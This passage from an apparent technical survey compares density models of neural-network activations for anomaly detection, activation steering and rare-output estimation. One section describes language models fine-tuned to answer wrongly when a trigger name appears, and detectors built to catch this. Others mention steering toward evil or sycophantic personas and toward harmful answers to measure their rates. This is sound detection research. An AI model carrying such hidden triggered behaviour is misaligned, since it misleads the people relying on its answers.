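A single Gaussian over all tokens handles this badly. In a 4,096-token sequence, one value of −1,277.5 at the first token gives its coordinate a standard deviation of about 20. Entries at other tokens typically vary by about 0.7. If this coordinate does too, an ordinary token could deviate by 10, or 14 times its usual variation, and still be only about half a standard deviation from the Gaussian's mean. The first token would be 64 standard deviations from the mean in every sequence.

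Both massive coordinates of LLaMA2-13B are large and negative at this same token, so their correlation across the sequence is above 0.99, even if they are unrelated at every other token. We can't infer from these magnitudes how strongly the remaining directions are correlated. Correlation alone is a problem for any score that treats coordinates separately, but not for the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for it.

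Fitting a separate Gaussian for each kind of position, or leaving out the tokens with massive values, avoids most of this. At a fixed position the massive values are nearly constant, so subtracting the mean removes them.

### Flows that improved on the Gaussian

A Gaussian is itself a flow with a single linear layer. In 2020, Zisselman and Tamar, in *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, proved that fitting such a flow by maximum likelihood gives exactly the sample mean and covariance. They used this as a starting point:

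1. Fit the linear layer, which standardizes the activations of an image classifier.
2. Add ten coupling blocks whose shifts and log-scales are initially zero, so that the complete flow still equals the Gaussian.
3. Train only the coupling blocks, with a separate set for each class and layer.
4. Combine the densities from several layers into one score.

Training therefore starts from the Mahalanobis baseline. On the first layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with Tiny ImageNet images as outliers, the Gaussian reached an AUROC of 0.970 and this residual flow reached 0.984. An ordinary flow without the linear start also reached 0.970, but its training was erratic.

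With the layers of the same network combined, and at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, the residual flow detected 77.5% of the Tiny ImageNet outliers and the Gaussian-based Mahalanobis score detected 56.7%. The layer weights for both methods were tuned on images altered to fool the classifier, because real outliers are unknown in advance. When the weights were tuned on real outliers instead, the figures were 94.6% and 90.8%. Much of the Gaussian's disadvantage therefore came from how its layers were weighted, not from the shape of the density.

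Both methods also nudge each test image toward higher density before scoring it. Without this step, the residual flow had a lower AUROC than the Mahalanobis score on house numbers for the CIFAR-100 ResNet (0.907 compared with 0.932).

Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, trained a ten-block Glow without class labels on activations from the last hidden layer of classifiers. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, it detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.088 for the pixel flow of Schirrmeister and colleagues. The table compares its results on two ImageNet classifiers with those of ReAct, which detects outliers using the classifier's outputs after clipping unusually large activations.

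| Outliers | ResNet50, flow | ResNet50, ReAct | Swin-T, flow | Swin-T, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 0.982 | 0.904 | 0.929 | 0.855 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.818 | 0.964 | 0.922 | 0.900 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.786 | 0.944 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.725 | 0.919 | 0.770 | 0.793 |

The flow is best at detecting textures, which look least like ImageNet's objects. With ResNet50, it is far worse than ReAct on everything else. Cook and colleagues compared their flow with four detectors based on classifier outputs, but not with the Mahalanobis distance, so their results don't show whether a flow is better than a single Gaussian.

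Scaling every activation to length 1 raised the ResNet50 result for iNaturalist from 0.498 to 0.818. Cook and colleagues explain that the length mostly reflects the classifier's confidence, so without scaling, an unusually clear picture of a cat could have a low density. Training for only one pass through the data also mattered a great deal. In one run on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for house numbers fell from 0.961 to 0.844 with long training. The decline began well before the loss on held-out ordinary images started to rise, so this loss can't be used to decide when to stop training.

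### Representations from larger encoders

Ding and colleagues tested diffusion densities on a broader set of encoders, the networks that turn images into activations. The ordinary images came from ImageNet, and the outliers came from four other collections. They computed each density by integrating the divergence of the diffusion model's velocity field, estimating the divergence with random vectors. This is practical for activations. On one graphics card, the model trained in about 12 minutes and scored 1,500 activations per second.

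The table gives the average AUROC over the four collections. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to a nearby training activation and needs no labels. The Mahalanobis score and one version of the diffusion model use class labels.

| Encoder | Numbers per activation | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Diffusion, no labels | Diffusion, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 768 | 0.925 | 0.960 | 0.952 | 0.964 |
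| Swin | 1,024 | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.916 | 0.920 |
| DeiT | 768 | 0.855 | 0.850 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| RepVGG | 2,560 | 0.878 | 0.861 | 0.820 | 0.834 |
| ResNet50d | 2,048 | 0.897 | 0.883 | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| BiT | 2,048 | 0.852 | 0.866 | 0.817 | 0.828 |

Ding and colleagues' conclusion that likelihood performs on par with the best current methods is true for ViT, where the diffusion model with labels had the highest average of all the methods they tested. On the other five encoders, both diffusion models did worse than the Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour score. Ding and colleagues suspect that the larger activations of the convolutional networks (RepVGG, ResNet50d and BiT) require a more expressive density model.

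They also tried encoders trained without labels. The diffusion model's average was 0.638 for MAE, 0.872 for DINO and 0.932 for DINOv2, and two simpler methods scored within about 0.03 of it on each encoder. With MAE, all three methods scored below 0.5 on iNaturalist, so the wrong ranking can also occur in activation space. A better density model would probably not have fixed this, since the nearest-neighbour score had the same problem.

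In another test, the ordinary images showed healthy tissue and the outliers showed tumours. The diffusion model reached 0.894 with an encoder trained on tissue images, but only 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs.

Ding and colleagues found that diffusion models with a lower loss on ordinary held-out activations detected outliers better, the opposite of what Cook and colleagues found. The studies used different encoders, density models and outliers, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

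### A flow kept only for its features

von Baußnern, Otterbach and colleagues (2021), in *DAAIN*, monitored a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They sampled 1,784 numbers from all its layers, at fixed random locations spread evenly over the image, and trained a flow on them. The anomalies were images altered by fog, frost, changed colours or a vertical flip, and images with small changes designed to mislead the network.

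The flow did not give the anomalous images lower densities than ordinary ones. But its densities for the various alterations were distributed differently, so von Baußnern and colleagues kept the flow as a feature extractor and scored its output vectors in other ways. The best method estimated a histogram for each output coordinate and summed the negative log-probabilities. Its average AUROC was 0.723, compared with 0.673 for the squared length of the output and 0.567 for the Mahalanobis distance.

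The best configuration for each alteration had an AUROC of 1.000 for fog and for flipped images, and 0.850 for frost. The AUROC was 0.574 for an attack that changed most of the network's output, and 0.517, hardly better than guessing, for an attack meant to make the network detect people. Even these figures are optimistic, because the configuration was chosen separately for each alteration.

### Alice, Bob and Llama

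EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested density models on language models that it had fine-tuned to behave differently depending on a name in the prompt. Each model answers questions correctly when the prompt mentions Alice, and gives a different set of answers, some of them wrong, when it mentions Bob. The researchers fitted detectors to activations from easy, ordinary prompts, then tested whether the detectors could recognize prompts that triggered Bob's answers. The detectors are meant to flag when a model produces an answer in an unusual way, even if nobody can check the answer itself.

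According to EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, methods that trace how activations contribute to the output did not consistently beat simple scores of the activations themselves. Scoring a whole batch of prompts together worked better than scoring them one at a time. In a later EleutherAI test, detection worked about equally well in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B for arithmetic questions, but every method did poorly with Llama on the other subjects.

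For the density test, the researchers used flows they had already trained on layers 23 and 29 of the base Llama 3.1 model, before any fine-tuning for Alice and Bob. The flows' base distribution was a Laplace distribution with independent coordinates, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. The researchers passed the quirky model's activations through the flows and first scored the outputs by their density under the base distribution, which generally worked poorly. They also scored the outputs by Mahalanobis distance, with a mean and covariance estimated from the task's own training data. This gave very similar results to the Mahalanobis distance of the raw activations on every dataset, so the flow did not improve detection.

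EleutherAI suggests that fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had shifted the outputs away from the base distribution. Such a shift can hide an anomaly. Suppose that activations along one direction have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in general text, while Alice's lie around 1.5 and Bob's around 1.0, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Bob's activations then have a higher density than Alice's under a density model fitted to general text, even though they are about five standard deviations from the mean of a Gaussian fitted to Alice's.

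Other explanations are possible, but all of them are conjecture. EleutherAI describes the first score as the base density without the log-determinant, so it was not the flow's density of the activation. Points with equal base densities can have very different densities under the flow, so leaving out the log-determinant could have changed the ranking.

The close agreement between the two Mahalanobis scores surprised the researchers, who expected the flow to change the distribution considerably. One explanation is that the flow was nearly linear over the narrow range of activations these prompts produce. Mahalanobis distances don't change under a linear map, so the two scores would agree almost exactly. Fitting a linear map from the raw activations to the flow's outputs would test this.

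Alice's and Bob's activations may also differ mainly in their means, in which case a more flexible density would help little. EleutherAI divided the squared distance between the two means by the total variance of the activations. This ratio predicted the Mahalanobis detector's performance very well, with three exceptions among all the models, datasets and layers, and it was lower for Llama than for Mistral. The earlier arithmetic for 4,096 dimensions predicts the same pattern, because a small shift is hard to detect amid the variation in all the other directions.

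On three datasets, Llama had not properly learned at least one of the two characters' answers, which left less to detect and may explain some of the failures. But EleutherAI stresses that detection also failed on other datasets where Llama was clearly quirky. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many features and scoring rules, and similarly found that detectors worked well on some tasks but none was effective across all models and tasks.

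### Density or prediction in robots

*Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) compares density with prediction error for detecting failures of a robot arm. A network predicts where the objects and the arm will move next from their recent positions. One detector raises an alarm when the prediction is wrong. The other uses a flow trained on the network's internal vector, and raises an alarm when the flow assigns that vector a low density. Both learn only from successful demonstrations.

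The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve and its standard deviation over five training runs. This area summarizes how well a score ranks failures above ordinary moments.

| Task | Prediction error | Flow density |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 80.0% ± 7.3 | 78.2% ± 11.7 |
| Sorting waste | 49.7% ± 4.0 | 48.6% ± 6.7 |

The averages were nearly equal, but the density score varied more between runs. Rolland and colleagues infer that a flow on complex internal vectors gives less reliable decisions. This is weak evidence, because with five runs each, standard deviations can easily differ by a factor of 1.6 by chance. In their main comparison, which used ten runs and other baselines, density-based detectors were fairly stable, and methods that compare each object's path with the demonstrations varied the most.

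The best detector overall needed no training. It measures how far each object strays from the demonstrated paths and how the correlations between the objects' movements change. Its area under the precision-recall curve was about 0.81 on both sets of tasks, while the best of the other groups' methods reached 0.44 and 0.35.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The encoder matters most in these results. ViT, DeiT, MAE and DINO all produce 768-dimensional outputs, but the same diffusion method's average AUROC ranged from 0.638 for MAE to 0.952 for ViT. Cook and colleagues found a possible reason when they trained flows on the activations of 80 ImageNet classifiers. The flows detected textures better when activations of the same class lay close together (correlation 0.72) and worse when activations spread widely over the space (−0.68). Classification accuracy did not predict how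 tightly the classes clustered. A language model's residual stream has no such classes unless a task creates them.

The effect of dimension is harder to isolate, because the encoders on which diffusion densities did worst relative to the Mahalanobis distance had 2,048 or more dimensions but were also convolutional networks. Cook and colleagues, however, got their best ImageNet result, 0.982 on textures, with 2,048-dimensional activations. The arithmetic suggests that high dimension hurts most when the anomaly affects only a few directions.

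Flows detected textures, fog and upside-down streets well, probably because these change many activations at once. Unfamiliar scenes and targeted attacks were much harder to detect. An attack needs to change only what affects the output, so most of the activation can stay normal. A language model's activations may change just as little when it switches from Alice's answers to Bob's. If labelled examples of the anomaly exist, a probe can be trained to find the direction that distinguishes it, which a density model can't identify without labels.

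Finally, the successful image detectors were trained on activations from the same network and the same kind of images as the ordinary test examples. EleutherAI's flows were trained on a base model's activations, then used to score a fine-tuned model's activations on narrow prompts. Any density model trained on general text, including the Generative Latent Prior, could face a similar shift on a narrow task. To separate this shift from the other explanations, one could train a flow on the quirky model's own activations for Alice's prompts, starting from the Gaussian as Zisselman and Tamar did, and score the activations for Bob's prompts by the full density. If this flow still only matched the Mahalanobis distance, the shift could not explain the earlier result.

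## Diffusion models of language-model activations

Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model, the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), by flow matching on residual-stream activations from two Llama models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (Llama1B and Llama8B). They built it mainly to repair activations that a researcher has edited and to find single units that respond to single concepts.

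For each Llama model, they processed a billion tokens of web text and collected the middle layer's activation at every token except the beginning-of-sequence marker, where massive activations usually occur. They rescaled each coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The GLP treats every token separately, so it doesn't learn which activations tend to follow one another in a text.

The network is a stack of feedforward blocks, each twice as wide as the activation. The four GLPs for Llama1B have 3 to 24 blocks and 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters, so the largest is about three times the size of Llama1B itself. The single GLP for Llama8B has 3.4 billion parameters. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one graphics card.

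In this section, t is the noise level, from 0 for a clean activation to 1 for pure noise. This reverses the direction of time used earlier for flow matching, so the network learns to predict the noise minus the activation.

### What the loss measures

The training loss for Llama1B followed the law

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1·C^−0.169,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. The first term is an estimated floor that no amount of computation would get below. Even a perfect model has some loss, because it can only predict the average velocity at each noisy point. The second term is the gap to the floor. Since 2^(1/0.169) is about 60, halving the gap takes 60 times as much computation. The largest run used about 2 × 10^19 operations, where the law gives a loss of 0.76. Another 60-fold increase would lower it to 0.64.

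A Gaussian is a more useful baseline for the loss than a model that always predicts a velocity of zero, which would have a loss of 2. If activations were normally distributed, the best velocity prediction along a principal direction with variance λ would have an average squared error of λ/(λ(1 − t)² + t²) at noise level t. Averaging over t gives (π/2)·√λ, and averaging that over all principal directions gives the loss.

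If the coordinates were uncorrelated, every λ would be 1 and the Gaussian's loss would be 1.57. Correlations lower the loss, because the variances still average 1 but their square roots average less than 1. If a tenth of the directions held 91% of the variance, with the variance spread evenly within that tenth and within the rest, the Gaussian's loss would be 0.92. So we can't tell from a loss of 0.76 how much the GLP has learned beyond the covariance matrix. Luo and colleagues don't report the Gaussian's loss, although one could compute it from that matrix alone.

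### Why a single Gaussian could win on Fréchet distance

To check the GLP's samples, Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 of them with 50,000 real activations by Fréchet distance. For means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, the distance is

|μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. In one dimension this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A variable that is −1 or +1 with equal probability has the same mean and standard deviation as a standard normal variable, so the distance between these two very different distributions is zero.

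The floor in the table is the distance between two sets of real activations, which differ only by chance.

| Compared with real activations | Llama1B | Llama8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations (floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Largest GLP | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The SAE had an easier task because it reconstructed real activations while the GLP started from noise. The GLP still did better on both models, and its distance on Llama1B fell from 0.68 to 0.53 as it grew from 3 blocks to 24.

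But samples from one Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the training activations should score close to the floor, even if the real activations form clusters or curves that the Gaussian misses completely. On Llama8B, that score would be about 2.60, much better than the GLP's 5.93. The Fréchet distance therefore shows that the GLP's mean and covariance are still somewhat wrong, but it can't show that the GLP has learned anything beyond them.

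Luo and colleagues also plotted samples along the two directions in which real activations vary most. With at least 20 denoising steps, the generated and real points looked much the same. SAE reconstructions looked equally realistic, so this kind of plot doesn't distinguish between the two methods.

Another check measures how much Llama's prediction loss rises when its activations are replaced with reconstructions. The GLP produces each reconstruction by taking a real activation at noise level 0.5 and denoising it in 20 steps.

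| Rise in prediction loss | Llama8B, base model | Llama8B, chat model |
|---|---|---|
| GLP | 0.051 | 0.086 |
| SAE | 0.198 | 0.222 |

This test can detect errors that the Fréchet distance misses, because its result depends on what later layers do with the activation. It also shows that a GLP trained on the base model works reasonably well on the chat model. The comparison with the SAE is less informative, because the GLP receives a noisy copy of the activation it must reconstruct. A model that received a clean copy could return it unchanged and score 0. At noise level 0.5, the copy can retain up to half a bit per coordinate, or 2,048 bits, while the SAE must encode the activation in a few active features. A model can also reconstruct activations well without assigning correct probabilities.

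### What a calibration test would require

The paper and its appendices report no likelihood or coverage test. Both are possible because the GLP is a continuous flow with a computable density. One could apply the chi-squared test to held-out activations, or compare their log-densities under the GLP with those under a Gaussian.

The most relevant test for repairing activations would be simulation-based calibration, with a held-out activation as the true value and a copy of it at noise level 0.5 as the observation. The test could rank a probe's scores and would require no labeling. It needs a sampler that adds fresh noise as it denoises, because the GLP's own sampler is deterministic and returns only one clean activation for each noisy one.

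In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) came closer to testing calibration. They used a language model's activations at the prompt to predict its average activation over the answer, which varies because the language model samples its words at random. They trained two predictors, a Gaussian and a conditional flow with 353 million parameters, on 500,000 prompts with four answers each, and compared the predictions with real answers to new prompts.

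The energy score is the average distance from the forecast's samples to the real answer, minus half the average distance between two samples. It is a proper score, and lower is better. The variance ratio is the forecast's variance divided by the variance among the real answers.

| Prompts | Energy score, Gaussian | Energy score, flow | Variance ratio, Gaussian | Variance ratio, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
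| LMSYS (same source as training) | 0.0669 | 0.0675 | 1.53 | 1.30 |
| WeirdChat | 0.0698 | 0.0685 | 1.96 | 1.86 |
| IFEval | 0.1033 | 0.1003 | 1.55 | 1.83 |

The flow outperforms the Gaussian by at most 3% on new kinds of prompts and does slightly worse on familiar ones. The choice of target may partly explain this, since averaging over a whole answer tends to make a distribution closer to Gaussian.

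A calibrated forecast has a variance ratio of 1 only if its mean is exact. Suppose the answers to a prompt have a variance of 1, and the forecast mean has an average squared error of 0.5. A calibrated forecast then needs a variance of 1.5. He and Jiralerspong treat a ratio of 1 as ideal, which suggests that all these forecasts are too wide, but the published ratios could also come from well-calibrated forecasts with imperfect means. Ranking the real answers among the forecast samples would show whether they do.

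### How the GLP repairs an edited activation

Activation steering can make a language model's text incoherent if the added vector is too long. The GLP's repair adapts a method that turns unrealistic images into natural ones:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation.
2. Rescale each coordinate as in training. Call the result a.
3. Mix it with random noise ε to get 0.5·a + 0.5·ε.
4. Follow the GLP's predicted velocity from noise level 0.5 to 0 in 20 steps.
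5. Undo the rescaling and give the result to the next layer of Llama.

One can see this as Bayesian inference, assuming that the edited activation a is a natural activation x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The posterior density of x is proportional to p(x)·exp(−|x − a|²/2), where the GLP supplies the prior p(x). A posterior draw would balance closeness to a against plausibility as an activation.

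The actual procedure differs from this in two ways, which a single coordinate x illustrates. Suppose natural values of x are standard normal and the edited value is 4.

| Method | Mean of the result | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| Extra noise, then random denoising | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| Extra noise, then deterministic denoising (GLP) | 2.83 | 0.71 |

Step 3 adds noise to a value that is already noisy under the Bayesian reading, which makes the results in the second row too spread out. The deterministic sampler then changes the mean, because it stretches the mixture of natural values and noise from a standard deviation of 0.71 back to 1. This multiplies the edited value's contribution of 2 by 1.41, so the result keeps more of the edit than the exact posterior does.

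The assumed Gaussian noise is also unrealistic, because a steering vector deliberately pushes the activation in one direction rather than randomly in all of them. The GLP also receives no information about the prompt except what remains in a, although the neighbouring tokens would help determine which activations make sense there. Luo and colleagues list the separate treatment of tokens as a limitation and suggest that conditioning on the clean activation could preserve more information.

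Still, the same calculation suggests why the repair works. If natural activations have standard deviation s along some direction, the procedure keeps a fraction s/√(s² + 1) of an edit in that direction. This fraction is 95% for s = 3, 71% for s = 1 and 10% for s = 0.1. The procedure therefore removes most of an edit in directions where natural activations vary little and keeps most of it where they vary a lot. For normally distributed activations, a single matrix multiplication would have the same average effect.

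The repaired activation is almost surely not one that a prompt could produce. Mishra and colleagues proved this for steered activations, and it also holds for repaired ones. The repaired activation depends on continuous random noise, so it has zero probability of exactly matching an activation produced by one of finitely many prompts.

### Steering results

Luo and colleagues tested the repair with three kinds of steering vector. With each one, the repaired activations gave a better trade-off between fluency and the intended concept:

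- On the Llama8B base model, they used 500 random directions from an SAE, each with a description such as "terms related to scientific testing".
- On the chat model, they used vectors for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas.
- On both model sizes, they used the difference between average activations for positive and negative text.

In one example, plain steering toward positive sentiment made the model repeat that it had been a very good student. With the repair and stronger steering, it continued with a varied sentence about a childhood story. The repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the activation. On Llama1B, GLPs trained with more compute also gave better results.

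Another language model graded most of these outputs. For sentiment, Luo and colleagues confirmed the improvement on 1,000 text openings, using a separate classifier and Llama's own likelihoods. The repaired text isn't always good. In their examples of the evil persona, both methods scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency at the steering strengths they compared.

The tests show that steering repaired with the GLP works better than plain steering. None of them includes the Gaussian version of the repair, so they don't show that a diffusion model is necessary.

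### Concepts in single units

The GLP's internal units, which Luo and colleagues call meta-neurons, can also serve as probes. For each of 113 yes-or-no concepts, they chose the single unit that best separated positive from negative examples on validation data, then measured its AUROC on new examples. On Llama8B, one unit detected text about baseball players with an AUROC of 0.99, while the best unit for contradictions reached 0.74.

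*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* repeats the experiment on two sizes of ESM-2, a transformer that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. The concepts are 110 annotations from a protein database, such as particular structural domains. The table gives the average AUROC of the best single unit.

| Source of the unit | Llama1B | Llama8B | ESM-2, 8 million parameters | ESM-2, 650 million parameters |
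|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.845 | 0.872 |
| Coordinate of the residual stream | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.833 | 0.872 |
| Neuron in a feedforward layer | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.877 | 0.850 |
| GLP unit | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.903 | 0.932 |

The GLP is best on all four models. On Llama8B, it had fewer units to choose from than the SAE (98,304 versus 131,072), so a larger choice of units can't explain its advantage there.

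GLP units can't contain more information about a concept than the activation they come from. When Luo and colleagues trained probes on all the units at once, the GLP and the raw activations both reached 0.94 on Llama8B, and the SAE reached 0.90. The GLP's advantage over the raw activations therefore disappears when a probe can combine many units.

The protein researchers tested this explanation. A linear combination of SAE features predicted each winning GLP unit with a median R² of 0.76 on the smaller ESM-2 and 0.73 on the larger. A probe combining up to 20 SAE features matched the single GLP unit on 94 of the 104 concepts where the GLP had won on the smaller model, and on 101 of 105 on the larger.

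They conclude that the GLP mostly concentrates information that the SAE spreads over several features. For example, suppose 20 independent features each rise by half a standard deviation when a concept is present. A single feature has an AUROC of 0.64, while a unit that sums all 20 has an AUROC of 0.94. Concentrating the information is useful to someone who wants to inspect one unit per concept, but it doesn't uncover new concepts.

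The GLP's advantage also depends on the concept. On ten continuous properties, such as a protein's electric charge, the GLP was best on the smaller ESM-2, but the SAE had a slightly higher average correlation on the larger one (0.569 vs. 0.555).

The protein GLPs also improved with computation, with a reported exponent of 0.056, compared with Luo and colleagues' 0.169 for Llama. The two aren't directly comparable, because the protein runs covered too small a range to estimate a floor, so their exponent describes the total loss, while the Llama exponent describes the gap to the floor. Over the same range of computation, the total loss in the Llama law falls with an exponent of about 0.1, so the real difference is smaller than the gap between the reported exponents.

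### Typicality lost after decoding

The protein researchers also steered the smaller ESM-2 to change a protein's hydrophobicity, charge or stability. In each of 30 rounds, they masked 10% of the amino acids, edited the activations at those positions, and let ESM-2 choose new amino acids. They measured the effect of steering as the change after steering up minus the change after steering down. At a moderate steering strength, the effect on hydrophobicity was 0.08 without the repair, which could easily be chance, and 1.58 with it.

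The GLP's loss served as the measure of how unusual an activation is. Real activations had an average loss of 0.869, and the most strongly steered ones averaged 1.743. A single repair lowered the steered average to 0.944, removing about 91% of the excess over real activations.

This evidence is partly circular because the same GLP repaired the activations and evaluated the results. A low loss can also be misleading. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) warn in *DUO* that diffusion models can reconstruct out-of-distribution images as well as ordinary ones, or better. For example, with a normal distribution and a noise level of 0.5, the ideal model's loss per coordinate averages 2 for typical points but only 1 at the centre, where samples almost never fall. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high loss might flag unusual activations, but this test would miss outliers of this kind, as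 would a density threshold.

When the researchers fed the finished protein sequences back into ESM-2, the activations were also no more typical with the repair than without it. ESM-2 computes these activations from the amino acids, so the repair can affect them only by changing which amino acids are chosen.

The finished proteins were also less likely to fold into a stable shape, according to a structure predictor. Its confidence score fell from 0.37–0.65 to 0.23–0.32 even when the researchers applied neither steering nor repair. The drop depended on how much of the protein the procedure rewrote, so the decoder was mostly responsible. A different decoder, which changed only a few amino acids, preserved the structure better but produced only weak steering.

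Even without steering, the repair raised hydrophobicity by 1.15 for proteins that started low and by 0.54 for proteins that started high. Without the repair, the changes were +0.35 and −0.28, so both groups moved toward the middle. If an exact diffusion model adds noise to activations from its own training distribution and then removes it, the results follow the same distribution, so no average should change. The upward drift therefore suggests that the GLP's distribution doesn't match the activations it repaired, possibly because it learned from ordinary amino acids but repaired activations at masked positions. The paper instead attributes the drift to a pull toward high density, which an exact model wouldn't have.

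### Adding a text description

A GLP provides no control over which concept an activation expresses. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow that is also conditioned on a text description, such as "Be helpful". To edit an activation, it runs the flow partway back toward noise under a description of the current behaviour, then forward again under a description of the desired one. The same flow can therefore handle many kinds of steering. In steering persona traits, UniSteer had the highest trait scores on all three language models tested, counting only answers that a judge found coherent enough.

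The same model is also used to classify activations. For each candidate label, the method runs the activation partway toward noise and back under that label, then chooses the label with the smallest reconstruction error. If the flow were integrated exactly, this would return the starting point whatever the label, so the error comes only from taking a limited number of steps. The error may still be informative, since it grows where the velocity changes quickly, but it is not a likelihood and doesn't give a probability for each label. Computing the activation's density under each label and applying Bayes' rule would give those probabilities.

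### Fitting a curve to one concept

Other methods describe only the activations for one family of concepts, such as the days of the week. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They reduced the activations to 64 dimensions, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months, but has two ends for letters and ages.

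Moving the activation along the curve steers the model from one day to another, whereas the usual method moves the activation in a straight line through the inside of the loop. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be only 22% of the radius from the centre, far from every day. In the experiments, straight-line steering made the probability jump between non-neighbouring days, while steering along the curve moved it from each day to the next.

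Distances along the curve also matched differences in the model's answers. For ages, the correlation was 0.999 for distance along the curve and 0.36 for straight-line distance.

This method needs a label for every activation, and the researcher has to decide whether the curve closes. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements. It trains an encoder so that two activations are close together when they lead to similar answers, then steers along the shortest paths under that distance. This steering reached the intended answer on all four tasks. Along the path, the model's answers stayed closer to natural ones than with earlier methods for weekdays and months, but not for letters and ages, which have more possible answers. Oozeer and colleagues treat a smooth surface as a useful approximation and don't claim that the activations actually lie on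 one.

A curve gives a named path from one concept value to another, which a GLP does not. But the curve contains no probabilities, and its points are averages, like the centre of a normal distribution, rather than typical activations. Steering along the curve still produces natural answers, so Llama can process an activation normally even if it isn't typical.

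## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

A density model's accuracy in the tail of a distribution is hard to check because nobody knows the true density of an activation. The probability of a rare output also depends on that tail, but anyone who can run the network enough times can measure it by counting how often the output occurs. Estimating this probability is therefore a good test of whether a fitted distribution is right in regions where it has no data.

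Suppose a network gives some output on one input in a billion, and we estimate that probability by the fraction of random inputs that produce the output. With a million inputs, there is a 99.9% chance that none will produce it and the estimate will be zero. If one does, the estimate will be one in a million, a thousand times too high. The relative standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of inputs that produce the output. An error of 10% therefore requires an expected 100 such inputs, or a sample of 100 billion.

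Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, activations of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of about 48,000 tokens. Each model computed a score, called a logit, for every token and always returned the token with the highest logit. The eight input distributions included random hexadecimal characters and random Python tokens followed by a colon. In all eight, tokens at different positions were independent.

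To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then chose 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use 65,536 runs, and with that many, counting returns zero about half the time even for a token with a probability of one in 100,000.

### Importance sampling

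Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution q, which makes the target output more common, and then corrects for the change. If p is the stated input distribution, the procedure is:

1. Draw inputs from q and run the model on them.
2. Give each input that produces the target a weight of p(x)/q(x), and every other input a weight of zero.
3. Average the weights.

The average is correct in expectation for any q that can produce every triggering input, but its variance is very high if q is poorly chosen.

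The toy unit max(0, x1 + x2) exceeds 8 with a probability of about 8 in a billion. Suppose we draw x1 and x2 from normal distributions with mean 4 instead of 0. About half of the samples now exceed 8, and each of these gets a weight of exp(16 − 4(x1 + x2)). With 1,000 samples, the estimate has a relative standard error of 8%. Counting would need about 20 billion samples to be as precise.

Wu and Hilton's Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the distribution at each position i separately:

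q_i(x_i) ∝ p_i(x_i)·exp(s_i(x_i)/T).

The score s_i uses gradients to estimate how much the token x_i raises the target's logit on average. The temperature T sets how strongly the method favours high scores. In the toy unit, both gradients are 1, and T = 1/4 gives exactly the shift to a mean of 4.

With T = 1/10, the means would be 10. Almost every sample would exceed 8, but most sums would be near 20, where the weight is about e^−100. A thousand samples would typically give an estimate below 10^−20. A sampler can therefore easily find triggering inputs and still badly underestimate their probability.

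ITGIS also has trouble when one token's effect depends on another. Suppose the target's logit is high only if the last two hexadecimal characters are the same. No character is better than another by itself, so changing the two positions separately can't favour all 16 matching pairs at once.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) avoids this by scoring whole inputs:

q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(M_t(x)/T),

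where M_t(x) is the logit of the target token t. This has the form of a posterior over inputs, with p(x) as the prior and the exponential in place of the likelihood. Normalizing it would require a sum over all possible inputs, so MHIS samples it with a random walk:

1. Pick a random position in the current input x.
2. Use the gradient of the logit to propose a new token there, which gives a new input x′.
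3. Move to x′ with probability min(1, q(x′)φ(x|x′)/(q(x)φ(x′|x))), where φ(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. Otherwise stay at x.
4. Repeat.

The normalizing constant cancels in step 3, and in the long run the walk visits inputs in proportion to q. The weights p(x)/q(x) still contain the constant, so the method has to estimate it.

Importance sampling also works when the prompt is fixed and the model samples its answer at random. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that steers a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweights the answers to estimate how often the unsteered model would give harmful ones.

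### Extrapolating from ordinary activations

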